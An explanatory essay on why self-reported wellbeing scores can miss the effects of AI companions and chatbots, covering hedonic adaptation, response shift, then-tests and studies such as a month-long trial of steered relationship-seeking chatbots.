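# Measuring how AI affects wellbeing when people's self-report baselines drift

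## What a wellbeing score measures and how its baseline can move

Wellbeing research studies how well people's lives are going, mainly through questionnaires. Close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. Researchers now ask the same kinds of question to find out whether life gets better or worse for users of AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend, partner or confidant), recommender systems (software that picks the next video, song or post) and assistants (general chatbots such as ChatGPT).

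Most of these studies compare wellbeing scores, the numbers people give when asked about their life, mood or loneliness. A score is meant to reflect the person's underlying wellbeing. Any comparison needs a baseline, the level or standard against which someone judges a later score, and baselines can move without anyone noticing. A person who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year may have got used to it, may judge life by a new standard, or may misremember how things were before. The score can then stay flat while the person's life improves or worsens.

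### What researchers ask

The most common question is about life satisfaction. The OECD (2025) recommends the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" in its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being*. People answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The phrase "these days" is deliberately vague because the question is meant to capture a considered judgement rather than a passing mood.

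Questions about mood cover a much shorter time. In the OECD's module, people rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). The period is short because people recall feelings best over short periods. But yesterday may have been an unusual day, so the OECD advises against using the module in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Some researchers shorten the period further by asking people several times a day how they feel at that moment, a method called experience sampling.

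Symptom scales measure feelings that persist. The WHO-5 questionnaire (WHO, 2024) has five positive statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People rate how much of the past two weeks each statement was true, from 0 to 5. The total, multiplied by four, gives a score out of 100, and a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), a family of screening forms for depression, also covers the past two weeks, but its items describe problems. On one item, people rate how often "feeling down, depressed or hopeless" has bothered them, from "not at all" to "nearly every day".

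Studies of AI often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which comes in several lengths. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave the 8-item version to 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial with the companion app Replika, used the 20-item version. A typical item on the 8-item form that UCLA distributes is "I lack companionship", with answers from "never" to "often". The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommends a three-item version that asks about loneliness indirectly ("How often do you feel left out?"), plus one direct question.

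*Measuring Online Wellbeing*, a review of the scales researchers use to measure wellbeing online, found that about two-thirds of them specify a time period and that these periods vary widely. Two studies of the same app can therefore disagree simply because participants in one rated yesterday and participants in the other rated their life in general.

### From a state to a number

A little notation helps to keep the possible errors apart. Let W be a person's underlying wellbeing, R the score they give, and t the time of the survey. Then

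Rₜ = fₜ(Wₜ) + eₜ

Here f is the reporting function, the rule by which a person turns their state into a score, and e is error. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, explains f with two schoolteachers who agree completely on how good a pupil's essay is but give it different marks because one grades more strictly. People grade their lives in the same way. They have to decide which parts of life to count, how much weight each deserves, and whether a 10 means the best life anyone could have or the best life realistically open to them. They must also fit a feeling with no logical upper limit onto a scale that stops at 10, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* points out. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports that many of the 100 UK residents interviewed never use the top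 of the scale.

The error term covers whatever else affects the answer on the day, such as the weather or the previous question. The National Academies' *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues*, a chapter on survey methods, describes an experiment in which questions about politics lowered people's ratings of their own lives by about 0.6 of a point on a ladder-type scale, roughly the effect of becoming unemployed. It also cites British data in which people rated their lives about half a point higher by telephone than face to face. Errors that vary at random from person to person largely cancel in a big sample, but switching from face-to-face interviews to telephone halfway through a study would shift the average and look like a change in wellbeing.

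Research on wellbeing typically assumes that answers are comparable over time, as Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, notes. In the notation, f stays the same from one survey to the next. To see what happens when it does not, take a survey at time 0 and another at time 1. The change in the score splits exactly into these parts:

R₁ − R₀ = [f₁(W₁) − f₁(W₀)] + [f₁(W₀) − f₀(W₀)] + (e₁ − e₀)

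The first bracket is the change in the person's state, with both the old and new states graded by the later standard. The second bracket is the change in the standard, which is the difference between the grade the person would now give their old state and the grade they gave it at the time. Studies that assume a constant f set this difference to zero. If the two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction, the score stays the same.

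### How the baseline moves

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a change in feeling while its cause persists. W itself moves back towards its old level, without any change in f. In an example the National Academies borrow from the health researcher Peter Ubel and colleagues, a man loses the use of his legs and his mood drops. Over time he takes up wheelchair basketball and stops dwelling on the jogging he can no longer do. His legs are no better, but his scores rise because he really does spend more of his day in good spirits.

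Recalibration is a change in f. Ubel gives the example of a woman who rates her chronic pain at 7 out of 10. Then she has kidney stones, which hurt far more. Afterwards she rates the chronic pain at 5, although it has not changed, because she has learned how bad a 10 can be. Health researchers treat recalibration as one form of response shift, which is any change in the meaning of a self-rating. A person may also change their idea of the thing they are rating, as might happen with AI companions. The 8-item loneliness scale includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it". A user who has come to count a chatbot as company could truthfully answer "often", which would lower their loneliness score. The score would be the same whether they had become less lonely or had come to mean something else by "companionship".

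Adaptation and recalibration can also influence each other. Fabian gives the example of someone who practises gratitude for being healthy during a lockdown. They start to judge life by a more generous standard, which makes them feel better, so a change in f produces a change in W.

Memory is the remaining source of drift. It matters whenever researchers ask people to recall their own baseline, as with the OECD's optional question about how satisfied they were one year ago. The answer depends on how the person now remembers the earlier W, and people tend to reconstruct the past from their beliefs about what should have happened. Fabian describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross, who put students through a study-skills course that had no measurable effect. Students who rated their skills at 6 out of 10 after the course recalled starting at 4, because they assumed the course must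 have helped.

Memory errors and recalibration are hard to tell apart in real data. New Zealand admits some migrants from Tonga by lottery, and a survey two to five years later asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The winners had moved and were earning more, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. The winners also placed themselves 0.75 of a step above where they remembered standing in Tonga. Fabian thinks life in New Zealand had changed what the steps meant to them, but accepts that the result could also be explained by the migrants assuming, like Ross's students, that such a big change must have improved things.

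Weak correlations between remembered and original answers are not enough to show that people's scales have changed. In the early years of a large German panel survey, people's recollection of their satisfaction a year before correlated only 0.5 with the answer they had given at the time. Some researchers attribute this to faulty memory, and Fabian thinks a changing scale explains it just as well. Ordinary noise may account for much of it, since Fabian also reports that when people answer a life satisfaction question twice within two weeks, their answers correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7.

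### Feeling a change without knowing its cause

Even if f never moved and everyone's memory were perfect, a person might feel a change and not know that the AI caused it. The effect of an AI product is the difference between a person's state with the product and the state they would have been in that same month without it. Nobody, including the user, can observe the second state.

Asking users directly does not solve this problem. Participants in the Replika trial filled in the loneliness scale and also judged the chatbot's social impact on them. To judge that impact accurately, a user has to notice a change, remember how things were before, and work out how much of the change came from Replika and how much from a new job or a better summer.

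Researchers also have difficulty telling whether a chatbot caused a change in wellbeing. In the ChatGPT trial, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain the fall. Surveys of existing users have the further weakness that people may have been lonely before they started using chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who use chatbots for companionship report lower wellbeing, and also that people with few offline friends are more likely to use them that way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of the companion platform Character.AI for about a year and found that more engaged users spent less time with other people in person. However, they measured in-person time only at the second survey, so the data cannot show whether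 users saw friends less because of the chatbot or turned to it because they already saw them less.

### A year of sevens

Suppose Ana rates her life satisfaction at 7 and then starts talking to a companion chatbot. She answers 7 again every month for a year. We can express W on the scale she used at the start, when a state of 7 would have led her to answer 7. At least four different histories could have produced this record.

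| History | W at the start | W after a year | How Ana grades at the end | Her rating of a year ago, if she remembers it well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7 | 7 | As before | 7 |
| A lift that fades | 7, then 8 for three weeks | 7 | As before | 7 |
| A hidden loss | 7 | 5 | Two points more generously | 9 |
| A hidden gain | 7 | 9 | Two points more strictly | 5 |

In the hidden-loss case, Ana might gradually stop arranging to meet the friends she used to see two evenings a week, because the companion is easier. She becomes lonelier and her days flatter, and by her old standard she would rate this life a 5. But she now compares each week with other recent weeks, so a week in which she talked to the companion every night seems good, and she sincerely writes down 7. If the decline is even, W falls by a sixth of a point a month, far less than the smallest step on the scale, so she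 would be unlikely to notice it in any given month.

The last column suggests a remedy that researchers call a then-test, in which Ana rates the beginning of the year again at the end of it. If she remembers well and grades both periods by her present standard, she gives the past a 9 and the present a 7, which reveals the hidden loss. If she assumes that the past was much like the present, she gives both a 7 and the loss stays hidden. A 5 for the past would be ambiguous, because she would give it after a hidden gain, but also if nothing had changed and she simply believed that the companion must have helped.

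The same scores fit even more histories once we ask what caused them. Perhaps Ana's sevens are accurate throughout, but her closest friend moved abroad in the spring, and she would have dropped to 5 without the companion. In that case the companion raised her wellbeing by two points, but this might not show in her scores or her own account. Or perhaps a promotion would have lifted her to 9, and the companion kept her at 7.

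### Why AI products make this harder

None of these problems began with AI, but AI products bring several of them together. Many people use these products daily or nearly so, and Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect assistants to become part of almost every area of life. Such a habit has no clear before and after, and its character can also change slowly. Among the 331 people in the Character.AI study who still used chatbots at the second survey, the number who described that use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year.

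The product may also change during a study, because companies update their models and recommender systems adjust to each user's clicks. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal records and could not tell whether the platform had changed during their study.

People without experience of AI are also becoming hard to find. Nearly half of the participants in the ChatGPT trial had already been using it in text form at least a few times a week. In the Character.AI study, half had been on the platform for more than a year before the first survey. For them, adaptation and recalibration might have mostly happened before the "baseline" score was taken, so flat scores from then on are weak evidence about how the product affected them at the start.

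Researchers disagree about which of Ana's histories is common and what to do about it. Their answers fall into six views:

- People adapt, so a flat score can be accurate.
- People change the standard behind their scores, so a flat score can hide a gain or a loss.
- Ordinary scores are reliable enough for most comparisons, in spite of some drift.
- Feelings should be sampled as they happen, before memory and overall judgement reshape them.
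- Wellbeing includes losses that people do not feel, so even a perfect record of feelings would be incomplete.
- Self-reports need evidence from outside the user to check them.

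## The view that people adapt, so a flat score can be accurate

In one of Ana's possible histories, the lift fades after three weeks. Psychologists who study hedonic adaptation expect this to happen often, because they think feelings respond more to changes in a person's circumstances than to the circumstances themselves. If the lift did fade, Ana's later sevens would be accurate, and a better questionnaire would not reveal a hidden gain.

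### Why feelings fade

The idea comes from research on perception. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge whether an object is heavy by comparing it with an adaptation level, which is roughly the average of what they have lifted before. A suitcase feels heavy to someone who usually carries a handbag and light to someone who unloads lorries. Helson thought people judge other experiences, including pleasant ones, the same way.

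Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness in 1971, as Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) recount in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. People enjoy whatever is better than what they are used to, but they soon get used to it. They would therefore need constant improvements to stay happy, a problem Brickman and Campbell called the hedonic treadmill. The two accepted some odd consequences of this view. For example, the happiest adults would be those who had a moderately unhappy childhood, because almost everything since would have been an improvement.

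Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, set out a version in which recent experience counts for more than distant experience:

ALₜ = a·Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·ALₜ₋₁

Here X is how good the circumstances are, AL is the adaptation level, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person adapts. How the person feels depends on the gap Xₜ − ALₜ. Take someone who is used to three hours of sunshine a day, with a = 0.5. Five hours on Tuesday feels 2 points better than neutral. If Wednesday has twelve hours and Thursday has four, five hours on Friday feels 1 point worse than neutral, even though Tuesday had the same amount of sunshine. If the five-hour days continue, the feeling recovers to −0.5 on Saturday and −0.25 on Sunday.

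In this simple form, everyone ends up feeling neutral, which is implausible because an average pizza still tastes good. Frederick and Loewenstein therefore add a constant c for the pleasure that remains once a person is fully used to something, so wellbeing becomes W = c + (X − AL). The adaptation level is a baseline within the feeling itself, so a change in it changes W even if f stays the same.

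Feelings can also fade because a person becomes less sensitive in general. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a new prisoner who is miserable in a seven-foot cell and would hardly care if it were nine feet. He becomes less miserable whether his adaptation level shifts or he is desensitised, but after a shift he starts to care a good deal about getting the larger cell, whereas after desensitisation he stops caring about either. Similarly, a user whose adaptation level has risen would be upset if an update made their AI companion worse, while a desensitised user might barely notice.

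### The lottery winners and the accident victims

The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims, all injured within the past year, rated their happiness at an average of 2.96 on a five-point scale. Because this was above the midpoint, many readers concluded that people can get used to almost anything.

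The study could easily have missed a real gain in the winners' happiness. With 22 people in each group, the winners would have had to be about 0.6 SD happier than the controls for the difference to reach statistical significance. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, put that gap at about 0.75 SD, which most psychologists would call large. They add that when patients turn out happier than outsiders expect, this mainly shows that outsiders predict badly.

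The main problem is that the researchers compared the groups only after the event, which a larger sample would not have fixed. To demonstrate adaptation, a study has to show that a feeling changed and then returned to its earlier level. With one survey, researchers cannot tell winners whose happiness rose and then fell from winners whose happiness never changed, or from winners who were less happy than the controls before they bought the ticket. Surveys of people who already use an AI companion have the same weakness.

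### What changed when researchers followed people for years

Researchers could test the treadmill theory properly once they had large panel surveys, in which the same people answer questions year after year. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction rose around the time of marriage and soon returned to its earlier level, much as the theory predicts.

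People vary a lot around that average. Diener and colleagues report that the people who reacted most positively to marriage tended to be above their old level many years later, while others suffered a lasting decline. The amount of change varied between people almost as much as their starting levels did. This may answer an objection from Replication Index (2026) that adaptation theory cannot explain couples who are still happy together after 50 years, since unhappy marriages offset these happy ones in the average.

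People adapt much less to some other events. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost fully. People who lost their jobs remained less satisfied even after they found new ones. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found little sign that men adapt to unemployment, and *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that life satisfaction falls further when people lose their jobs repeatedly. Diener and colleagues also describe a study that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those certified as fully disabled ended up 1.20 SD less satisfied than before and recovered very little.

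Some irritations grow over time. Frederick and Loewenstein cite interviews with people living near a new highway. Four months after it opened, 30% thought they would never get used to the noise, and a year later 52% thought so.

Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but revised the treadmill theory in five ways. People return to a level, often called a set point, that is usually positive rather than neutral. Set points differ from person to person, and life satisfaction, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings can each have their own. People adapt to the same event at different speeds, or not at all. Set points can also change. In German data covering 17 years, 24% of people were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five.

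*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) pooled longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications, covering four family events and four work events. Drawing on this and other reviews, Luhmann and Intelisano conclude that people on average adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years and to bereavement more slowly, while unemployment and disability have more permanent effects. However, *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being* (Lucas, 2007) lists divorce among the events with lasting effects. The pooled data also show that life satisfaction and mood can change at different rates, and in opposite directions after childbirth, so a flat life satisfaction score is poor evidence that mood is unchanged.

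Most of these studies had no comparison group of people who did not go through the event. Luhmann and Intelisano describe an exception by Yap, Anusic and Lucas. Married people's satisfaction again returned to its level before the wedding, but the satisfaction of similar unmarried people declined over the same years. Marriage had apparently kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

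The panel studies give good reason to expect some adaptation to an AI companion or assistant, but they don't show how much or how quickly. Marriage and job loss are far bigger changes than downloading an app, and they have clear dates.

### Adding up a feeling over time

If a benefit has worn off by the end of a study, people still enjoyed it while it lasted. To count it, we have to add up the effect over the whole period:

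Total effect = Σₜ (Wₜ − W⁰ₜ)

W⁰ₜ is what the person's wellbeing would have been at time t without the product. On a graph, the total is the area between the paths of wellbeing with and without the product. A before-and-after comparison measures only the gap at the end.

Suppose the companion improves Ana's circumstances by 2 points, she adapts at a rate of a = 0.5 per month, and without it she would have stayed at 7 all year. She is 2 points happier in the first month, 1 point happier in the second and half a point happier in the third. The table compares this with other possibilities in point-months (a point-month is one point of wellbeing for one month).

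| What happens | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 12 | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gain that fades completely | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | +4 |
| A gain that fades to half a point | +2 | +1.25 | +0.88 | +0.5 | +9 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A loss that fades completely | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −4 |

Surveys at the start and in month 12 would show no change in three of these four cases, although one of the three is a gain and another a loss. A very short study can instead overstate the effect. A researcher who found a 2-point gain in the first month and assumed it would last would credit the companion with 24 point-months over the year, six times the true figure in the first row.

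In the formula, the adaptation level moves each month by a times the gap between X and AL, so the monthly gains add up to the total rise in the adaptation level divided by a. For Ana, that is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 point-months. If the company shuts the companion down, her circumstances drop back at once, but her adaptation level is still 2 points too high. She feels 2 points worse than normal in the first month, 1 point worse in the second, and so on, for a total loss of 4 point-months. On a strict treadmill, these losses cancel all her gains. She comes out ahead only if part of the benefit was the kind captured by c, which does not fade while she has the companion.

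Opponent-process theory, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, also predicts a rebound, but explains it as an automatic bodily reaction against the original feeling. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of a couple on an early date, who are thrilled to meet, settle into contentment over the evening, and miss each other badly when they part. A researcher could find delight, contentment or sadness depending on when they surveyed the couple.

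Measuring the area therefore requires repeated surveys, especially in the first months after a major event, when wellbeing varies most. It also requires a stable reporting function. If Ana's grading drifts during the year, the total will include that drift as well as how she felt.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feelings about an AI fade in this way. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour the chatbot showed, such as humour, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience, and signs of interest in the user.

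They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained the vector, another list of numbers, to be added to the activations at one layer of the model. Adding it made the model's replies warmer and more personal, while subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They produced five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adding all or half of the vector, subtracting all or half of it, or leaving the model unchanged. In tests, even stronger steering kept the model's style steady when simulated users asked it to behave differently.

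The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five versions. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. On average over the month, people preferred a moderately friendly chatbot to the friendliest one.

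Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress, which was how much people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

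Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones, while participants felt less and less understood. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect that coming loss more than a steadily growing attachment.

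Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. Both rose for 45.2%, both fell for 18.1%, and only liking rose for 13.8%. The 23.0% includes people who spent the month discussing policy with the coldest chatbot, so it does not measure the effect of friendliness, which was smaller. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. There was about one more for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

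A shifting adaptation level could produce the same pattern without anything like addiction. As people get used to a friendly chatbot, they get less pleasure from it but feel worse when they lose it. Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows. They are more worried here because people also felt less understood over time.

Since people may misjudge their own attachment, the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye did it on unpaid time. Still, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). Some may just have been polite, so the researchers looked at a second study, in which 1,506 people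 had only one session with the AI. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and those willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may have been more inclined to say goodbye from the start.

The friendlier chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and another for social health. At the end of the month, the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but a small effect of friendliness on the final scores.

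These results do not show whether talking to an AI for a month is better than not doing so, because everyone in this trial had a chatbot. To address that question, the researchers again used the single-session group as a comparison. People who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than people who had discussed it once, while a month of emotional conversations made no difference. This comparison has the same weakness as the one about goodbyes, because the two groups were not randomly assigned and adjusting for starting scores cannot remove every difference between them. The comparison of topics within the month-long trial is more reliable because the researchers assigned the topics at random. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to policy.

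The health results also depend on a before-and-after comparison, so they could miss an early benefit. One of the questionnaires, the WHO-5, covers only the past two weeks, so a lift confined to the first fortnight would not affect the final score. Mood ratings taken around the conversations suggest a small lift. The relationship-seeking versions left people in a better mood than the relationship-avoiding ones, by an average of about 2.5% of the scale's length, and the benefit shrank over the month. These ratings cover only the minutes after a chat, so they don't measure how much better people's days were.

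### Adaptation, boredom or a higher standard

Kirk and colleagues attribute the fading ratings to habituation, but boredom is another possibility. Participants did the same paid task twenty times and chose their topics from a menu of 25, so the conversations may have become repetitive. If so, the chatbot was offering less than before, and the decline in ratings would not count as adaptation, which requires the cause to stay the same.

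Boredom cannot fully explain the narrowing of the gap from 11 points to 4, because people came to find the colder chatbots more engaging. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 points a session for the relationship-avoiding ones, so rising ratings account for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Helson's theory would predict both changes, because each group gets used to its own chatbot and stops finding the warm one a treat or the cold one a disappointment.

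The same convergence would appear if participants changed their standards. Each participant talked to only one version during the month, and may have started to treat it as the normal chatbot when grading new conversations. People may also raise their standards when they see better models elsewhere, which could affect ratings on comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena too. The two kinds of chatbot scored about the same on helpfulness throughout the month, which is some evidence against a general change in grading, though people could become stricter about charm alone.

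Economists have the same difficulty with the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average life satisfaction stays flat over decades of economic growth. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that the hedonic treadmill and a change in how people use the scale predict the same scores, and that no study has definitively separated them.

Behaviour can help show whether people feel differently or only use words differently. Frederick and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which injured veterans held a finger in hot water. Those with severe past injuries took longer to call it painful than those with milder ones (10.1 seconds against 4.7) and kept the finger in for longer (58 seconds against 27). This suggests that they felt less pain and didn't just use the word differently, although they may also have expected more endurance of themselves. Kirk and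 colleagues have similar evidence about wanting from the goodbye test. They had no such test for liking, but they could have created one by letting people chat for as long as they wished after the paid minutes ended.

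## The view that people change the standard behind their scores

If Ana has simply adapted to her companion, her sevens are accurate. Researchers who study recalibration take the hidden loss and the hidden gain more seriously. In both, W changed over the year and f changed with it, so her score stayed at 7.

### From training courses to hospital wards

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to research on organisations. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski distinguished three ways people's answers can change. For example, a team might rate its own cooperation at 6 out of 10 before a workshop, then rate it again afterwards. Under alpha change, the team measures cooperation as before, so any change in the score reflects a real change in cooperation. Under beta change, the team recalibrates the scale, perhaps because its members have seen how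 well another team works and now save the high marks for that. Under gamma change, the team redefines cooperation and may no longer count politeness as part of it.

The term "response shift" comes from work that George Howard and colleagues published in 1979. They studied a training course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic at the end than at the start, but said in interviews that the course was beneficial. Howard suspected that the course had changed what they regarded as dogmatic, so they judged themselves more harshly at the end.

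*The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* explains that researchers who compare such ratings usually assume that a person's internal standard stays the same between surveys and does not differ between the treated and control groups. A trial of an AI companion could break both assumptions. Someone who spends a month with an always attentive chatbot may start to expect more attention from friends and so judge their own loneliness more harshly, while people in the control group have no such reason to change their standard.

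In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz brought these ideas together for health research. They described three ways in which the meaning of a self-rating can change:

- Recalibration is a change in the internal standard, as with the chronic pain that a patient rated lower after kidney stones.
- Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of life counts. After a car crash that permanently limits someone's movement, relationships may matter more to their quality of life than physical abilities do.
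- Reconceptualization is a change in the idea of the thing rated. Someone who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Vanier and colleagues later proposed a stricter definition, under which response shift occurs when the change in what a questionnaire is meant to measure does not fully explain the change in the score. For example, if two groups' wellbeing changes by the same amount, but the scores of the group that has just had a health crisis change differently, something besides wellbeing is affecting that group's answers. This could be a wish to please the researcher, so Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, added that the cause must be a change in what the rating means to the person.

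### Asking people to rate the past again

Howard's remedy was the then-test, in which people rate their starting point again right after the second survey. Suppose Ana rates her life at 7 before she gets the companion and 7 again a year later. On the then-test, she gives her old life an 8.

| What the researcher wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the plain scores | 7 − 7 | 0 |
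| Change in Ana's life, by her present standard | 7 − 8 | −1 |
| Change in her standard | 8 − 7 | +1 |

The −1 and the +1 are the values of the two bracketed terms in the earlier formula. Ana's life became one point worse and her grading became one point more generous, so the plain comparison showed no change.

The main objection is that memory alone can produce the same gap. Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective well-being*, point out that the then-test can show that recalibration or recall bias is present, but not which. Ana may have forgotten some bad weeks. She may also be inferring her past from a theory of change, as Ross's students did after their study-skills course. If she has read that companion apps make people lonely, she may assume that her life used to be better and answer 8. Effort justification would have the opposite effect. After hundreds of evenings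 with the companion, she may want to believe they were worthwhile and remember her old life as a 6.

Prati and Senik note that the paralysed accident victims in the 1978 lottery study rated their lives before the injury higher than the control group did. Their standard may have changed, or they may have remembered the past too fondly, and it is hard to tell which.

Some researchers reply that the then-test asks people to re-evaluate an earlier state rather than remember a number, and that three months is too short for people to forget much. Others expect patients to remember a change they felt deeply. Neither reply addresses people's theories of change, which can mislead them however much time has passed.

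A better reply is to measure the memory error separately with a recall test, in which people try to remember the answer they originally gave. If a group first averaged 7.0, remembers having answered 7.3 and now re-rates the past at 8.0, the method attributes 0.3 of the difference to memory error and 0.7 to recalibration. Blome and Augustin doubt that the two can be separated so fully. People who have forgotten their answer may reconstruct it by recalling how they felt and grading that feeling by their new standard, in which case some recalibration is counted as memory error.

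Schwartz and colleagues instead asked patients with multiple sclerosis to recall a fact, whether they had used walking aids. They treated any errors as pure recall bias and subtracted that amount from the gaps in ratings of subjective symptoms such as fatigue. But people probably remember whether they used walking aids better than they remember how tired they felt.

Blome and Augustin think anchor recalibration is more promising. At the start, people describe in their own words what the best and worst scores would mean. Later they reread those descriptions and place them on the scale as they now understand it. Patients who tried this found the comparison difficult, so Blome and Augustin suggest having people describe every answer option at the start. Later, people would fill in the questionnaire twice, once by their present understanding and once by their old descriptions. Any difference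 between the two sets of answers would be recalibration. The method would be too laborious for a long questionnaire but suit a short one, and a study of AI companion users could adopt it easily.

Patients describe changes of standard in their own words. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of qualitative research, found that researchers in ten of 14 studies had inferred recalibration from what patients told them. Many patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, and some lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. *The clinical significance of adaptation to changing health*, by Schwartz, Bode and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found that measured response shifts were generally small, with the largest for fatigue. Small shifts still matter in AI research if the products' effects are also small.

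### Looking for a shift in the pattern of answers

Frans Oort proposed a method in 2005 that does not rely on memory at all. It needs a questionnaire with several items, such as a loneliness scale, and a structural equation model, which is a set of equations that links people's answers to something the researcher cannot observe directly. For item i at time t,

xᵢₜ = τᵢₜ + λᵢₜFₜ + eᵢₜ

Here x is the answer and F is the common factor behind all the items, in this case loneliness. The loading λ is how strongly the answer rises with loneliness. The intercept τ is the expected answer at a fixed level of loneliness, and e is whatever affects this item alone.

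Researchers fit the model to both surveys and test whether the loadings and intercepts stayed the same. If an item starts or stops loading on the factor, Oort takes this as a sign of reconceptualization. A stronger or weaker loading suggests reprioritization. A changed intercept suggests that people have moved the whole scale up or down for that item, and a change in the spread of e suggests that they have stretched or shrunk it.

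*Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement* applied the method to patients with high blood pressure in a four-week disease management programme. Their general mental health deteriorated, but they rated their social functioning better than this decline would predict. The model's intercept for social functioning was higher, which the researchers attributed to recalibration. They thought meeting other patients might have changed the standard people compared themselves with.

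Another explanation is that the programme improved only people's social lives. Blome and Augustin raise this as a general problem with the method, because a real change in only one item looks the same as a new standard for that item. This would be a serious problem in research on companion chatbots. If a chatbot makes people feel that they have someone to talk to but doesn't otherwise reduce their loneliness, the model could misclassify its main benefit as a measurement error.

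The method also fails in the opposite way. If people start to grade every item half a point more generously, no item stands out, and the shift appears in the model as a real fall in loneliness. The method also cannot be used on the single life-satisfaction question, because one answer has no pattern to examine.

Other statistical methods have similar gaps. In *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021), Sébille, Lix and colleagues compared 11 methods, including interviews, and found that every one left room for other explanations. Sprangers and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot use any existing quantitative method to attribute results unequivocally to a change in meaning.

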